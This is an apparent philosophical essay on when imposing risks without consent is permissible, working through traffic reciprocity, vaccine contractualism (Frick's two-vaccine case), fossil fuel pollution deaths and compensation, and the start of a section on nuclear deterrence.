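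This rests on a principle of equal security, which Fletcher modelled on Rawls. Everyone has a right to as much safety as is compatible with the same safety for everyone else. Ordinary drivers respect that right even though they endanger each other, but a negligent driver violates it. Fletcher contrasted this with the view, which he thought dominated American courts, that victims must bear their own losses from any risk whose total benefits exceed its total costs. On that view, a farmer whose crops are flooded by a company floating logs downriver may get nothing because the logs are worth more than the crops.

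Fletcher called his approach a "strategy of waiver". By driving, a person gives up some of her security to do something risky, so she cannot demand that other drivers preserve it. This is close to inferring consent from use, but it is more persuasive because the driver imposes on others the same kind of risk they impose on her, as well as enjoying a product. If she tried to veto everybody else's driving while continuing to drive, she would be claiming a protection that she refuses to give, so she has no reasonable ground for objecting even if she never agreed to the risk.

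Exempting reciprocal risks from the consent test has two problems. First, Fletcher was deciding who pays after an accident, not who may drive. He accepted that society may often need to distribute risk unequally. His remedy was compensation rather than a ban, and compensation is of little use to people who are killed. Second, equal risks can be pointless. If two neighbours fire rifles across each other's gardens for fun, and neither wants to be shot at, the symmetry hardly makes it acceptable.

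Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, goes further and finds no compelling moral reason to care about reciprocity. He argues that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity. Both seem to matter on the road. A pedestrian who must cross a highway to reach the only shop has less choice about the risk than a motorist out for a Sunday drive, and benefits less from the traffic.

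Hansson proposes a default right against risk, with exemptions that take benefits into account. In the basic exchange described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, A may drive and expose B to certain risks, and in return B may drive and expose A to the same ones. Because modern life is more complicated, people can also exchange different kinds of risk and benefit. A risk is then acceptable if it belongs to "an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage", where "her" means the person exposed. The system must therefore benefit her on fair terms, not just make the country as a whole richer.

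### Who is left out of the exchange

Fletcher himself said that motoring imposes a nonreciprocal risk on pedestrians. But many pedestrians drive at other times, and he wondered about a motorist who runs down a man walking to his own parked car. It would be odd to treat that man as someone who only bears the risks of driving because he was on foot when he was hit. If risks imposed at different times can offset each other, most adults in a country with many cars impose reciprocal risks on one another.

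Hansson's bargain gives a blind woman permission to drive, which she cannot use, so she has to gain in some other way. She probably does, since buses, ambulances and delivery vans use the same roads. Hansson also allows that an equitable system may have to remove or compensate for inequalities that come from disability. Cheap, reliable transport for people who can't drive would be an obvious way to do this.

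Whether traffic works to her advantage depends on what it is compared with. She may well be better off than she would be in a city with no motor vehicles. But she would be better off still if they moved at 20 miles an hour, and driving faster puts her in more danger mostly to save other people time. If the comparison is always with having no cars, almost any way of running the roads would meet the condition. It seems fairer to ask whether the people exposed to the risk also do reasonably well compared with how they would do under the safer arrangements available. Motoring in itself meets that standard, but much of what motorists do may not.

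The condition is hardest to meet in poorer countries. WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026) reports that low- and middle-income countries have about 60 percent of the world's vehicles but 92 percent of its road deaths. A villager who walks beside a new highway and rarely rides on it gets little from the exchange, even if it benefits the drivers.

Children can neither drive nor vote, and traffic is the leading cause of death from the ages of 5 to 29. One can reply that children will later drive too. Fletcher mentions the legal philosopher Charles Fried, who imagined a pool of risk in which dangers at different times offset one another, so that the risk a girl imposes when she drives at thirty makes up for the risk she faced from traffic at six. This arrangement may be good for her ex ante, meaning judged by her prospects before anyone knows who will die. But if she dies at six, it is not good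 for her ex post, meaning judged by what actually happens to each person.

Parents complicate this, because they can reasonably accept some risk for a child to get her to school or to a doctor. NHTSA's *Pedestrians* reports that 17 percent of the children under 15 who died in American traffic crashes in 2024 were on foot. Many of the others were presumably passengers, with a parent or another adult driving. But a parent has no say over the stranger who speeds past the house, and a child's inability to endanger drivers in return seems like a reason for them to take more care near her.

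By Fletcher's test, a truck and a small car do not impose the same risk on each other, so the symmetry does not hold even among drivers. NHTSA counted 5,340 deaths in crashes involving large trucks in 2024, and only 920 of the dead were in the trucks. Of those 920, 360 died in crashes with other vehicles, while 3,753 people in the other vehicles died, about ten times as many. The figures don't show who was at fault.

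Freight can still meet Hansson's condition, because the driver of the small car eats food and wears clothes that came by truck. This argument holds only if the trucks are no more dangerous than the deliveries require, and it doesn't apply to a commuter who buys an unnecessarily heavy car for his own protection. Some of his safety comes from shifting risk to the people in the other car. The other driver can offset that risk only by buying a heavier car too, which puts pedestrians in more danger.

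## Vaccines: risks that benefit each person exposed to them

With most vaccines, the child who runs the small risk of a bad reaction is also the child the vaccine protects, whereas a heavier car protects its driver by endangering other people. This suggests an exemption from the consent requirement that doesn't depend on people endangering one another equally. Perhaps it is acceptable to impose a risk on someone without their consent if it makes that person safer overall.

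People may be vaccinated without their consent, either because they are too young to give it or despite having refused. The oral polio vaccine also poses a risk to people who never took it, because it contains a live virus that can spread.

### A five-dollar fine

When smallpox broke out in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1902, the board of health ordered residents to get vaccinated. A pastor named Henning Jacobson refused, saying that a childhood vaccination had made him seriously ill. The state law, reprinted in *Balancing in Modern Vaccination Policy* (2015), let boards of health require vaccination when they thought it necessary for public safety. The boards had to provide it free, and anyone who refused had to pay five dollars. Jacobson would not pay, and his case reached the Supreme Court.

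In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the Court upheld the law by seven votes to two. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that constitutional liberty does not mean freedom from all restraint, and that a community may defend itself against an epidemic. But he added that a state could not act arbitrarily or go far beyond what public safety required, and he suggested that courts could protect an adult for whom vaccination would be dangerous. The decision did not let officials vaccinate Jacobson by force; he could refuse and pay the fine.

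Harlan's argument is about the danger that unvaccinated people pose to others, so it would hold even if the vaccine did not benefit Jacobson. Jacobson had not agreed to the risk of the vaccine, and his neighbours had not agreed to the risk of catching smallpox from him, so a strict rule against imposing risks without consent would forbid both the board's order and his refusal. This is the paralysis problem again. A small fine seems a sensible compromise, though it burdens a poor family more than a rich one.

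Most routine vaccines go to young children, who can't consent, so their parents decide. According to *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)* (Rizek, 2025), the 1986 federal vaccine law in the United States led to rules on informed consent and on reporting bad reactions. But a parent's signature is not the child's consent, and parents have this authority largely because other people expect them to use it for the child's good. A signature would not excuse a doctor who gave a baby a vaccine that was plainly bad for the child. With infants, the benefit to the patient seems to provide most of the justification that consent provides with adults.

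### Catching polio from a vaccine

Polio spreads mainly when virus from one person's faeces reaches another person's mouth. The virus multiplies in the intestine and can then invade the nervous system and cause paralysis, as WHO's *Poliomyelitis (polio)* explains. The oral vaccine contains live, weakened polioviruses, which also multiply in the intestine. A vaccinated child sheds them for several weeks, and other children can pick them up. This usually benefits those children, because it immunises some whom the vaccinators missed. But the vaccine virus can mutate as it copies itself and regain the ability to paralyse.

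The weakened virus in oral polio vaccine sometimes regains the ability to paralyse in the vaccinated child or someone close to them. A common estimate is one case of paralysis for about every 2.7 million doses. Where few children are immune, the virus can also pass from child to child for a year or more, changing until it behaves like the original "wild" virus. WHO (2026) counted 529 people paralysed by these circulating vaccine-derived strains in 2023, 463 in 2024, 245 in 2025 and 95 in 2026 up to late July. Another WHO bulletin (2026) counted 52 people paralysed by wild virus in 2025, so the vaccine-derived strains paralysed almost five times as many people that year.

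That comparison understates the vaccine's benefit, because wild polio is now rare largely as a result of vaccination. When the worldwide eradication campaign began in 1988, polio was paralysing about 350,000 people a year. A child the vaccinators never reached was still much safer with the campaign than without it, even counting the risk from the vaccine strains. So bystanders can also benefit in expectation.

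This is harder to say to a child today in a country that has had no wild polio for years. Wealthy countries mostly use an injected vaccine made from killed virus, which cannot give anyone polio, and the United States has used only that kind since 2000. But it costs more, needs trained staff and does less to stop the virus spreading from person to person, so a poor country that relied on it alone might have more cases of paralysis. As with traffic speed, whether the bystander benefits depends on which alternative was realistically available.

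Health agencies treat the vaccine strains as a problem they have to solve rather than an acceptable harm. Medical Brief, a health news site, reports that type 2 strains cause about 90 percent of these outbreaks, and that researchers have developed a type 2 vaccine designed to be less likely to turn dangerous. The international campaign intends to eventually stop all use of oral vaccine, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Annual Report*.

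### A million children and two vaccines

Contractualism, a moral theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, gives the most careful defence of the idea that a policy is acceptable if it is good for each person exposed. On this theory, an act is right if it is permitted by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. This is a form of hypothetical consent in which, unusually, people may object only on their own behalf, and nobody may add up many small complaints to outweigh one large one. In Scanlon's example, a worker called Jones is getting painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room during a World Cup match, and freeing him would interrupt the broadcast for fifteen minutes. He must be freed however many millions are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his.

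Contractualists disagree about how much weight to give a person's complaint when that person faces only a chance of harm. Ex ante contractualists base the weight on each person's prospects, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of death gives a person a thousandth of the complaint that certain death would.

Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) defends this view with a case in which a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated, and only one of two vaccines can be produced. Vaccine 1 is certain to save every child's life, but the virus will still paralyse one of each child's legs. With Vaccine 2, each child independently has a 999 in 1,000 chance of escaping unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying because the vaccine fails.

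With Vaccine 2, about 1,000 children will probably die who would have lived with Vaccine 1. The chance that all million survive is 0.999 to the millionth power, which is less than 1 in 10^400. Frick still thinks we should choose Vaccine 2.

To see why, we can ask what is best for one child, Ann. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, values a life in full health at 10, a life with one paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0. Vaccine 1 gives Ann a certain 8, while Vaccine 2 gives her an expected 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Ann would pick Vaccine 2, and the same calculation holds for each of the other 999,999 children. Whatever happens, those who choose Vaccine 2 can tell every child, or the parents of every child who dies, that "we did what was in your own best interest", which they could not have told anybody if they had chosen Vaccine 1.

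A third vaccine in Frick's case would save 999,000 children unharmed and certainly fail for 1,000 others, whom doctors can already identify by a genetic trait. The expected number of deaths is the same as with Vaccine 2, but those 1,000 children would be certain to die, and nobody could tell them that the choice was for their own good. Frick would therefore use Vaccine 1 instead. A utilitarian, who adds up everyone's well-being, has no such reason to treat the second and third vaccines differently.

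The argument is uncomfortable, though, because ex ante contractualism limits how much danger each child may face but puts no separate limit on how many children may die. If life with a paralysed leg is rated at 8, Vaccine 2 remains the better bet for Ann as long as her chance of dying is below 20 percent. The same reasoning would therefore permit a vaccine that killed 190,000 of the million children to spare the rest a paralysed leg. Rating a paralysed leg at 9.9, on the grounds that it is not nearly as bad as an 8 implies, would still allow almost 10,000 deaths.

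### The hostage in the last box

Rüger thinks the view gives too much weight to what people don't know. Suppose doctors have tested all million children and identified the 1,000 for whom the third vaccine will fail, but a computer breakdown destroys the names before anyone reads them. As far as anyone can tell, each child's chance of dying is now one in 1,000, just as with Vaccine 2, so the ex ante reasoning permits what it prohibited before the names were lost. Yet the same children will die for the same reason, so it is strange that losing a file could make this acceptable.

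In his other example, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, 25 made of extra-heavy glass and the last of ordinary glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the last box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose glass will stop the bullets but crack and permanently disfigure the hostages, leaving each at 9.5 out of 10. If you refuse to choose, he will kill everyone. When you can see that a woman named Zeta is in the last box, a contractualist must save her, because her complaint is far stronger than anyone else's.

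If the boxes are instead opaque, neither you nor the hostages know who is in which, and each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the last box. If the shooter fires at that box, each hostage's expected well-being is 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62. If he fires at the others, it is 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5, or about 9.52. Firing at the last box is therefore in every hostage's interest ex ante, so on Frick's view you should let him kill whoever is in it.

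The verdict depends on the number of hostages. With 20 instead of 26, the same sums come to 9.5 and 9.525, so you should save the person in the last box after all, even though nobody's injury is any worse or better. Rüger thinks this is the kind of adding up that contractualism was meant to avoid, since it lets many small harms together outweigh one person's death.

A defender could reasonably answer that the hostages themselves would choose to have him shoot at the last box. If all 26 had talked it over and agreed to take the chance, shooting would be much easier to defend. But under ex ante contractualism, he may shoot even if nobody has asked them. The difference suggests that showing that a risk is good for someone isn't a complete substitute for their agreement, at least when there is time to ask.

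*Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019) describes a similar worry that Scanlon had about medical research. A rule might force a few people, chosen at random, to undergo painful and dangerous experiments. Everyone would probably gain from the discoveries, and each person's chance of being chosen would be tiny, so the rule could be in everyone's interest beforehand. Yet hardly anyone would accept it. One possible reply is that to carry out the rule, a doctor must face a particular unwilling patient whose prospects are now terrible. A vaccination campaign never reaches such a point, because nobody picks out a child to die. This reply seems right about the experiments, but it doesn't help with the opaque boxes, where the victim's identity stays hidden until the shot.

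### What to say to those who die

Ex post contractualists would ask how the choice could be justified to the children who die. Some are virtually certain to die, and each will lose far more than the use of a leg. Not knowing beforehand who they will be is no reason to discount that loss. So ex post contractualists would choose Vaccine 1, leaving a million children on crutches to save about a thousand lives.

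Many people find that hard to accept, and applying the view to ordinary life threatens to bring back paralysis. The view forbids any practice that is nearly certain to kill someone if everyone else would lose only convenience without it. Rüger suggests that ex post contractualists could also weigh the total loss of well-being when it is great enough, as Frick himself does in some other cases. But he has misgivings, because a theory doesn't explain much if its defenders can turn to another principle whenever it gives the wrong answer.

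Frick's example makes the two views look further apart on vaccines than they usually are. His Vaccine 1 saves every life, so only choosing Vaccine 2 leads to any deaths. Real vaccines mostly prevent deaths, so people also die without them. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses ambulances that speed through traffic. If they run over one person but save two who would otherwise have died on the way to hospital, someone dies either way, and an ex post contractualist can let the greater number break the tie. Similarly, ex post contractualism can permit a measles vaccine that very rarely kills, since measles kills far more often.

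The people who die from a vaccine may still not be the ones who would have died without it. A child who dies after a vaccination might never have caught the disease, and her parents will find little comfort in the other children the vaccine saved. Ex ante contractualists can at least tell them that the vaccine was the best choice for their own daughter at the time she received it.

### A dollar before or half a million after

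They have more trouble explaining why a child who survives with an injury should receive any money. In the United States, Congress created a program in 1986 that pays such compensation. The Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026) describes a bargain in which people who think a vaccine has harmed them can claim compensation without proving fault, and manufacturers get protection from lawsuits. A tax on vaccines funds the payments. According to the website PolicyRisk, the tax is 75 cents per dose, and awards for pain and suffering or for a death are capped at $250,000, not counting medical costs and lost earnings.

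According to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, the federal agency that runs the programme, the law presumes that a vaccine caused an injury if the injury appears on an official table and meets the table's conditions. The government then has to prove another cause. For any other injury, the claimant must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused it or made it significantly worse. About 60 percent of awards come from settlements in which the government has not accepted that the vaccine was responsible.

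By August 2026, 13,310 claims had succeeded and 13,360 had failed. The programme had paid out about $5.6 billion, roughly $5 billion of it to claimants and the rest to lawyers. For claims filed from 2006 to 2024, it compensated 11,050 people while manufacturers distributed 5.65 billion doses. That is about two people per million doses, although HRSA gives the figure as one. The actual injury rate could be higher or lower, because vaccines may not have caused the injuries in many settled claims and some injured people never file.

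The law also covers bystanders, so someone who catches polio from a person who took the oral vaccine can claim compensation. Of 310 petitions over the oral vaccine, 158 succeeded.

Most people think the injured are owed this money. Endörfer argues that ex ante contractualism can't explain why. He borrows the example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path and never flies. Everyone living there has a one-in-a-million chance of being hit by debris from a plane, and Jeb is hit and loses an arm. Suppose $500,000 would make up for the injury. The airlines could promise that sum to anyone who gets hurt, or they could give everyone under the flight path 50 cents in advance and nothing afterwards. Both offers have an expected value of 50 cents per person. If the airlines raised the advance payment to a dollar, a person who cared only about expected value would prefer it. On this view,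 Jeb would then have no complaint about losing his arm, because he had already been paid the dollar. Endörfer calls this conclusion callous.

By the same reasoning, Congress could close the vaccine injury compensation programme, refund the 75-cent tax on each dose and tell the parents of an injured child that they had already received their share.

One reply is that people would still have a duty to help Jeb. Endörfer thinks the ex ante view has a problem however much help this duty requires. If people only have to get him to hospital, he remains far worse off than he needed to be. If they have to do enough to make up for his injury, ex post contractualists can allow air travel too, and Frick's ex ante view loses its main advantage, which is that it forbids less.

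A better reply is that sensible people buy insurance. Parents would surely rather have lifelong care for an injured child than save 75 cents. Endörfer answers that a large enough payment, such as $10,000 each, would change their minds. Paying that to the ten million people under the flight path would cost $100 billion, while compensating the ten likely to be hurt would cost about $5 million. He says contractualists can't object to the total, only to what each contributor has to pay, which might be small. So the insurance reply can fail in principle, but nobody is offering parents $10,000 a dose, and the reply may well justify the actual programme.

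It still makes the child's claim depend on what would have been a good deal before she was injured. Most people think she has a claim because of what happened to her, and the ex post view explains that directly. It seems best to decide whether to offer a vaccine based on people's prospects beforehand, and to decide what the injured are owed based on what happened to them.

### How well someone must know the odds

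The odds in Frick's case reflect what people know, but a fact they don't know may already determine a child's fate. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, discusses a government that must release a hazard over either Florida or California. In Florida, Bob Johnson will lose his leg. In California, exactly one of forty million people will die, because of a genetic trait that only that person has, but nobody knows who it is. Each Californian seems to face a tiny risk. Steuwer argues that the person with the trait can nevertheless object to certain death. If a truly random roulette wheel were going to determine the victim instead, no Californian would have that objection, and Steuwer would allow the government to choose California.

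Real vaccines can resemble the case of the genetic trait. Children with some immune deficiencies face a much higher risk from the live polio vaccine, whether or not a doctor has noticed the deficiency. If such a child's complaint always counted in full, one child whom no test can find could rule out an excellent vaccine. Frick takes a more practical view. According to Rüger, he would allow a vaccine when a test for the vulnerable children exists but would be extremely expensive. That seems right, provided that doctors use any test that is cheap and reliable, because a manufacturer shouldn't be able to improve its case by declining to find out whom its product will hurt.

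Vaccines therefore suggest an exemption with two conditions. First, the risk must improve the prospects of each person exposed to it, including bystanders and anyone known to be especially vulnerable, not just people on average. Second, somebody must know the odds well enough to show this. Doctors can compare a one-in-2.7-million chance of paralysis with the danger of polio because they have seen what happens after billions of doses. Researchers first test a new vaccine on small groups of people who have agreed to take part, or whose parents have agreed for them. If researchers couldn't tell whether a vaccine would kill one child in a million or one in ten, they could not honestly tell any parent that it was in the child's interest.

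## Fossil fuels: deaths among people who gain little

Fossil fuels kill far more people than New York's overhead wires did, and many of the victims burn little fuel themselves. A doctor can honestly tell patients that a vaccine is in their own interest, but nobody could honestly say the same about coal smoke to a family who live downwind of a power plant and have no electricity. None of the exemptions that excuse electricity, driving and vaccination seems to apply to fossil fuels.

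### One million deaths a year or eight million

Burning coal, oil and gas releases particles less than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across, small enough to travel deep into the lungs. These particles cause heart attacks, strokes and lung disease, but doctors can't tell which cases fossil fuels caused, so researchers estimate the deaths. They map how much pollution people breathe, use long-running health studies to work out how much it raises their risk of death, and use a computer model of the atmosphere to estimate how much of the pollution comes from fossil fuels.

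Small disagreements about the health studies have large effects on the estimated share of deaths due to pollution. If people in a smoky city die at 1.25 times the rate they would in clean air, then 0.25/1.25, or one in five, of the deaths there are due to pollution. If they die at 1.10 times the rate, the share is 0.10/1.10, or one in eleven.

McDuffie, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Source sector and fuel contributions to ambient PM2.5 and attributable mortality*, produced one of the lowest estimates. They estimated that outdoor particles killed 3.83 million people in 2017, counting deaths from six diseases. By switching off sources in their model, they attributed 27.3 percent of these deaths, or 1.05 million, to fossil fuels, with more than half of those from coal. They thought their fossil fuel estimate might be too low because their data did not assign some sources, such as the flaring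 of waste gas, to any fuel.

*Air pollution deaths attributable to fossil fuels* (Lelieveld, Haines and colleagues, 2023) estimates 5.13 million deaths in 2019, with a range of 3.63 to 6.32 million. It uses a different curve to relate pollution to risk, and it includes deaths from conditions outside the usual list of diseases. Those conditions account for about 1.1 million deaths, more than the entire lower estimate. The two estimates differ by similar factors at both steps of the calculation. Lelieveld's team attributes about 2.2 times as many deaths to outdoor air pollution from all sources, and it attributes 61 percent of those deaths to fossil fuels instead of 27 percent.

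The highest estimate is that more than 8 million people died from fossil fuel pollution in 2018, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Fossil fuel air pollution responsible for 1 in 5 deaths worldwide*. It comes from a team at Harvard and three British universities. In NRDC's *Fossil Fuel Air Pollution Kills One in Five People*, the researchers attribute the high figure to a more detailed map of local pollution and newer data on the danger of breathing low concentrations for years. The estimate is probably too high, because Lelieveld's team later got about the same number for outdoor pollution from all sources, including desert dust and wildfires.

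The Lancet Countdown, a yearly review of climate and health, shows how much death estimates depend on the risk curve. *The 2023 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* gave 1.2 million deaths for 2020. *The 2024 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* gave 2.09 million for 2021, using the same atmospheric model but newer risk curves. The new curves explain the increase, since the 2024 report found that deaths had fallen since 2016. Health Policy Watch's *Climate change is here and it's killing millions* gives the Countdown's figure for 2022 as 2.52 million.

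A toll of several million deaths a year seems more likely than either extreme, but even the lowest estimate is too high for fossil fuels to qualify for an exemption for tiny risks. That estimate is close to the number of people who die on the world's roads each year. Averaged over everyone alive, it means a yearly chance of death of about one in 7,000, roughly seventy times the cutoff Smith tried in the toaster example.

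### What cheap energy bought

Since 1800, life expectancy worldwide has risen from around 30 years to above 70, and income per person has risen more than tenfold. Coal and oil contributed to this by powering the pumps that brought clean water into cities and the trains and ships that carried grain to places where the harvest had failed. Manufacturers use natural gas to make the fertiliser that helps feed billions of people. It is hard to say how much of the gain fossil fuels explain, because sewers, vaccines and antibiotics also saved many lives, and some poor countries have become much healthier while burning little fuel.

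Still, outdoor air pollution shortens the average life by perhaps two years. If cheap energy accounts for even a small part of the forty years gained, the average person has come out ahead. That would be enough if only total harms and benefits mattered, but the exemption for vaccines requires a risk to improve the prospects of each person exposed to it. Some people may breathe the smoke and gain little from the energy, even if the average person benefits.

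### Who breathes the smoke

Three-quarters of the deaths that Lelieveld and colleagues attribute to fossil fuels occur in South Asia, East Asia, Southeast Asia and Oceania. By their figures, a person in South Asia has about a one-in-1,100 chance of dying this way each year, compared with about one in 2,300 in high-income countries, where people use far more energy.

Many of the people who breathe smoke from fossil fuels also burn them, and some of the world's poorest people breathe relatively little of it. In sub-Saharan Africa the yearly risk of dying from it is only about one in 6,600, because people there burn so little fossil fuel, and they have had few of its benefits for the same reason. Much of Asia's smoke comes from Asian power plants, factories and cars. Two commuters who drive through Delhi expose each other to about the same danger, as two pilots do. A street sweeper who owns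 no car breathes their exhaust all day but doesn't expose them to a comparable danger. He may gain from the city's growth, but he would gain more if the same growth came with cleaner engines.

People not yet born will live with the warming that these fuels cause but can do nothing to endanger us, so reciprocity fails completely for them. In July 2025 the UN's highest court set out what international law requires of states on climate change. The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) cites findings by the UN's panel of climate scientists that many of the changes will be irreversible for centuries or even millennia, and that about 58 percent of the greenhouse gases people had released by 2019 were emitted before 1990. Many of today's adults therefore already live with the effects of fuel that others burned before they were born.

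Future people will also inherit roads, hospitals and medicines that fossil fuels helped pay for, and many may be better off on balance. A family forced to leave a submerged atoll probably won't be. One objection, known as the non-identity problem, is that without coal, different people would have met and had different children, so that family would never have existed and cannot be worse off. This is a real puzzle, but the same reasoning would excuse someone who buried poison under a town, timed to leak in 200 years, so it can hardly settle the matter.

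### Paying people for the risk

If the people exposed did not agree and do not benefit, perhaps those who burn the fuel can compensate them. Nozick considered allowing a risky act if the agent compensates the people it disadvantages. McCarthy similarly thinks that even a justified infringement requires compensation. On his theory, the man who takes a stranger's drug to save his own life should pay for it afterwards, and so should anyone who imposes a risk. Compensation looks promising for fossil fuels, because if the benefits are as large as their defenders believe, the people who enjoy them could pay everyone else and still be better off.

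Holm argues that this brings the paralysis problem back. Suppose a woman drives to work. She slightly endangers every pedestrian on her route and everyone who breathes her exhaust, so she owes each of them a tiny sum. For each trip, she would have to find them, work out what each is due and pay. She could offer to pay only if somebody gets hurt, but Holm compares this to wanting to pay for a lottery ticket only if it wins. If imposing the risk itself infringes the right, she also owes the people who escape unharmed.

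Governments can get around some of this. A fuel tax that funds hospitals is a crude payment from drivers to everyone who breathes their exhaust, and drivers only have to pay at the pump. The American tax on vaccines works in much the same way. But such a tax only helps if one government can tax the polluters and spend the money on the victims. It can't compensate people who have died, and after an extinction there would be no one left to compensate.

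Emissions are a hard test because nobody knows who the victims are. In the smoky city, pollution causes one death in five. If 1,000 people die there, pollution killed 200 of them, but nobody can say which 200. The polluters could pay every bereaved family a fifth of the compensation owed for a death. Four-fifths of the money would then go to families whose relatives would have died anyway, and the victims' families would get only a fifth of what they are owed.

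Polluters could instead pay everyone who breathes the air. Steigleder discusses an argument by the legal philosopher Stephen Perry that makes this look odd too. Suppose a quarter of the men who work with a certain toxin will develop a severe lung disease. Perry says that only some of the men have the traits that let the toxin make them ill, and that the 25 percent figure reflects our ignorance of who they are rather than a share of harm that each man carries. If he is right, payments for exposure go mostly to people who were never going to lose anything. Perry still thinks that exposing the workers can wrong them all, so his argument counts more against payment as a remedy than in favor of excusing the polluter.

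The Court rejected several states' argument that nobody could assign responsibility for climate change because every country contributes to it. Scientists can calculate each state's share of past and current emissions, and other states' contributions do not excuse a state from paying for damage it helped cause. The injured state must still show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and its loss. If the size of the loss is uncertain, a court may award a lump sum in exceptional cases.

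Very little of this money has been paid, though. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement on climate change in 2015, they declared that its article on loss and damage gave no basis for liability or compensation. The Court also declined to treat "polluter pays" as binding on states unless a treaty spells it out. An exemption for people who pay compensation therefore doesn't excuse most past use of fossil fuels.

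### Condemning the precedent

All this makes it more attractive to answer the objection by accepting that the precedent was wrong. Perhaps many of the people who built and ran the coal plants did act wrongly, as the consent test implies.

The Court's opinion is good evidence for this answer. Law students from several Pacific islands campaigned for the opinion, and the government of Vanuatu took up their campaign. The judges held unanimously that states have a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate. They took this duty from older cases between neighbouring states, including a 1941 arbitration between the United States and Canada over the Trail smelter. That tribunal said no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury "by fumes" in another.

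Applying this to the whole atmosphere was difficult because no single source of emissions changes the climate. The Court reasoned that the danger comes from the sum of everyone's emissions, so each state must do its part to reduce that sum even if its own activities would be harmless in isolation. Each state must act with due diligence, which means taking the measures reasonably open to it, and the standard gets stricter as the harm becomes more likely and more serious. A state may break the law if it fails to protect the climate, including through the way it produces fossil fuels, licenses exploration or pays subsidies, although emitting greenhouse gases is not unlawful in itself.

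The opinion does not bind anyone. In May 2026 the UN General Assembly backed it by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Iran voted against it, according to allAfrica (2026). Internazionale's *Obbligati ad agire* (2026) predicted that the vote would have no immediate practical effect, but noted that some courts had already cited the opinion. One of them found that the Dutch government was doing too little to protect people on the Caribbean island of Bonaire.

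A unanimous court and 141 governments accept that some of this conduct may be unlawful. They could be wrong about morality, but their agreement makes it hard to argue that condemning the conduct is absurd.

The Court did not decide when the duties began, so its opinion doesn't settle whether they applied to a mill owner in 1850, who could not have known what carbon dioxide would do. Holm doubts that someone who unknowingly imposes a risk owes compensation for it. But the mill owner could see the soot on his neighbours' washing, and might have owed them something for that.

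The Court also did not adopt a consent test. States must consult others about serious dangers, but Vanuatu cannot veto another country's coal mine. The Court's position is closer to Hansson's default right, so the opinion supports defenders of that right more than those who want every exposed person to have a say.

### The lives that a ban would have cost

Defenders of fossil fuels can answer that doing without them would also have killed people. A child who died of cold or hunger because her country had no coal would not have consented to that either. If the consent test rules out both allowing fossil fuels and banning them, it leaves a government no permissible option.

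A defender of the test might say that failing to supply coal is different from poisoning someone. This distinction works for a private company that never opens a mine, but less well for a government that closes one, because the government is taking away something people rely on to stay alive.

The health research partly supports the answer. McDuffie's team estimated that outdoor smoke from wood, dung and other solid biofuels killed 767,000 people in 2017, not counting deaths from smoke inside homes. They noted that a family that switches from these fuels to fossil energy may get cleaner air at once. If a woman who cooks over a dung fire switches to a gas stove, the fossil fuel improves her own prospects, much as a vaccine does.

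But people could usually have had electricity with less pollution from coal. *Mortality risk from United States coal electricity generation* estimates that particles from American coal plants killed more than 43,000 people a year between 1999 and 2007, counting only those covered by Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people over 65. By 2020 the figure was 1,600. Operators had fitted filters, closed old plants and switched to other sources, and people still had electricity. So most of the earlier deaths weren't necessary to supply electricity, and a plant owner who could have prevented them at moderate cost can't use the child in the cold house as an excuse.

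The objection's third premise, that the builders did not act wrongly, is therefore true of only part of this history. Burning coal to heat homes and pump water in 1900, with nothing better available, was probably justified even though it killed people who had not agreed, but running an unfiltered plant in 2000 probably wasn't. The use of coal in 1900 is still a counterexample to any rule that always requires each person's consent. To permit it, such a rule would need an exemption for very large benefits to other people. That exemption is dangerous because almost anyone with an ambitious project can promise such benefits. It is easier to accept when the benefits are already visible and there is no safer way to get them.

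Nozick thought that people who forbid a risky activity for their own safety should compensate those the ban disadvantages. If a town bars a man with epilepsy from driving, for example, it should help him pay for other transport. The Paris Agreement similarly obliges rich countries to help poorer ones pay for cutting emissions and coping with climate change. A rich country that tells a poor one to leave its coal in the ground without offering anything in its place also risks the lives of people who never agreed to the risk.

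## Nuclear deterrence: whole populations held at risk

Smoke is an unwanted side effect of coal power, but nuclear deterrence depends on the danger it creates. A state threatens to answer an attack with nuclear weapons so that no rival can expect to gain by attacking, and rivals must believe there is some chance it would carry out the threat. Joseph Nye, in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* (2023), calls this the usability paradox: the weapons must be usable enough to deter an attack, but making them too easy to use makes a catastrophe more likely. Deterrence therefore always leaves some risk of nuclear war. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and more than half of humanity lives in countries that don't, where people have no vote on deterrence policy but could still die in a nuclear war.

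### Famine in countries that did not fight

In 2022, climate scientists who simulated a range of nuclear wars expected hunger to kill far more people than the bombs. Soot from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere, spread around the world and block sunlight for years. In the largest war they modelled, mainly between Russia and the United States and its allies, 4,400 weapons kill 360 million people directly. Three or four years later, the world's crops yield about 90 percent fewer calories. By the end of the second year, 5.3 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the model have no food. This assumes that countries stop trading food and feed people half the grain they now give to livestock.

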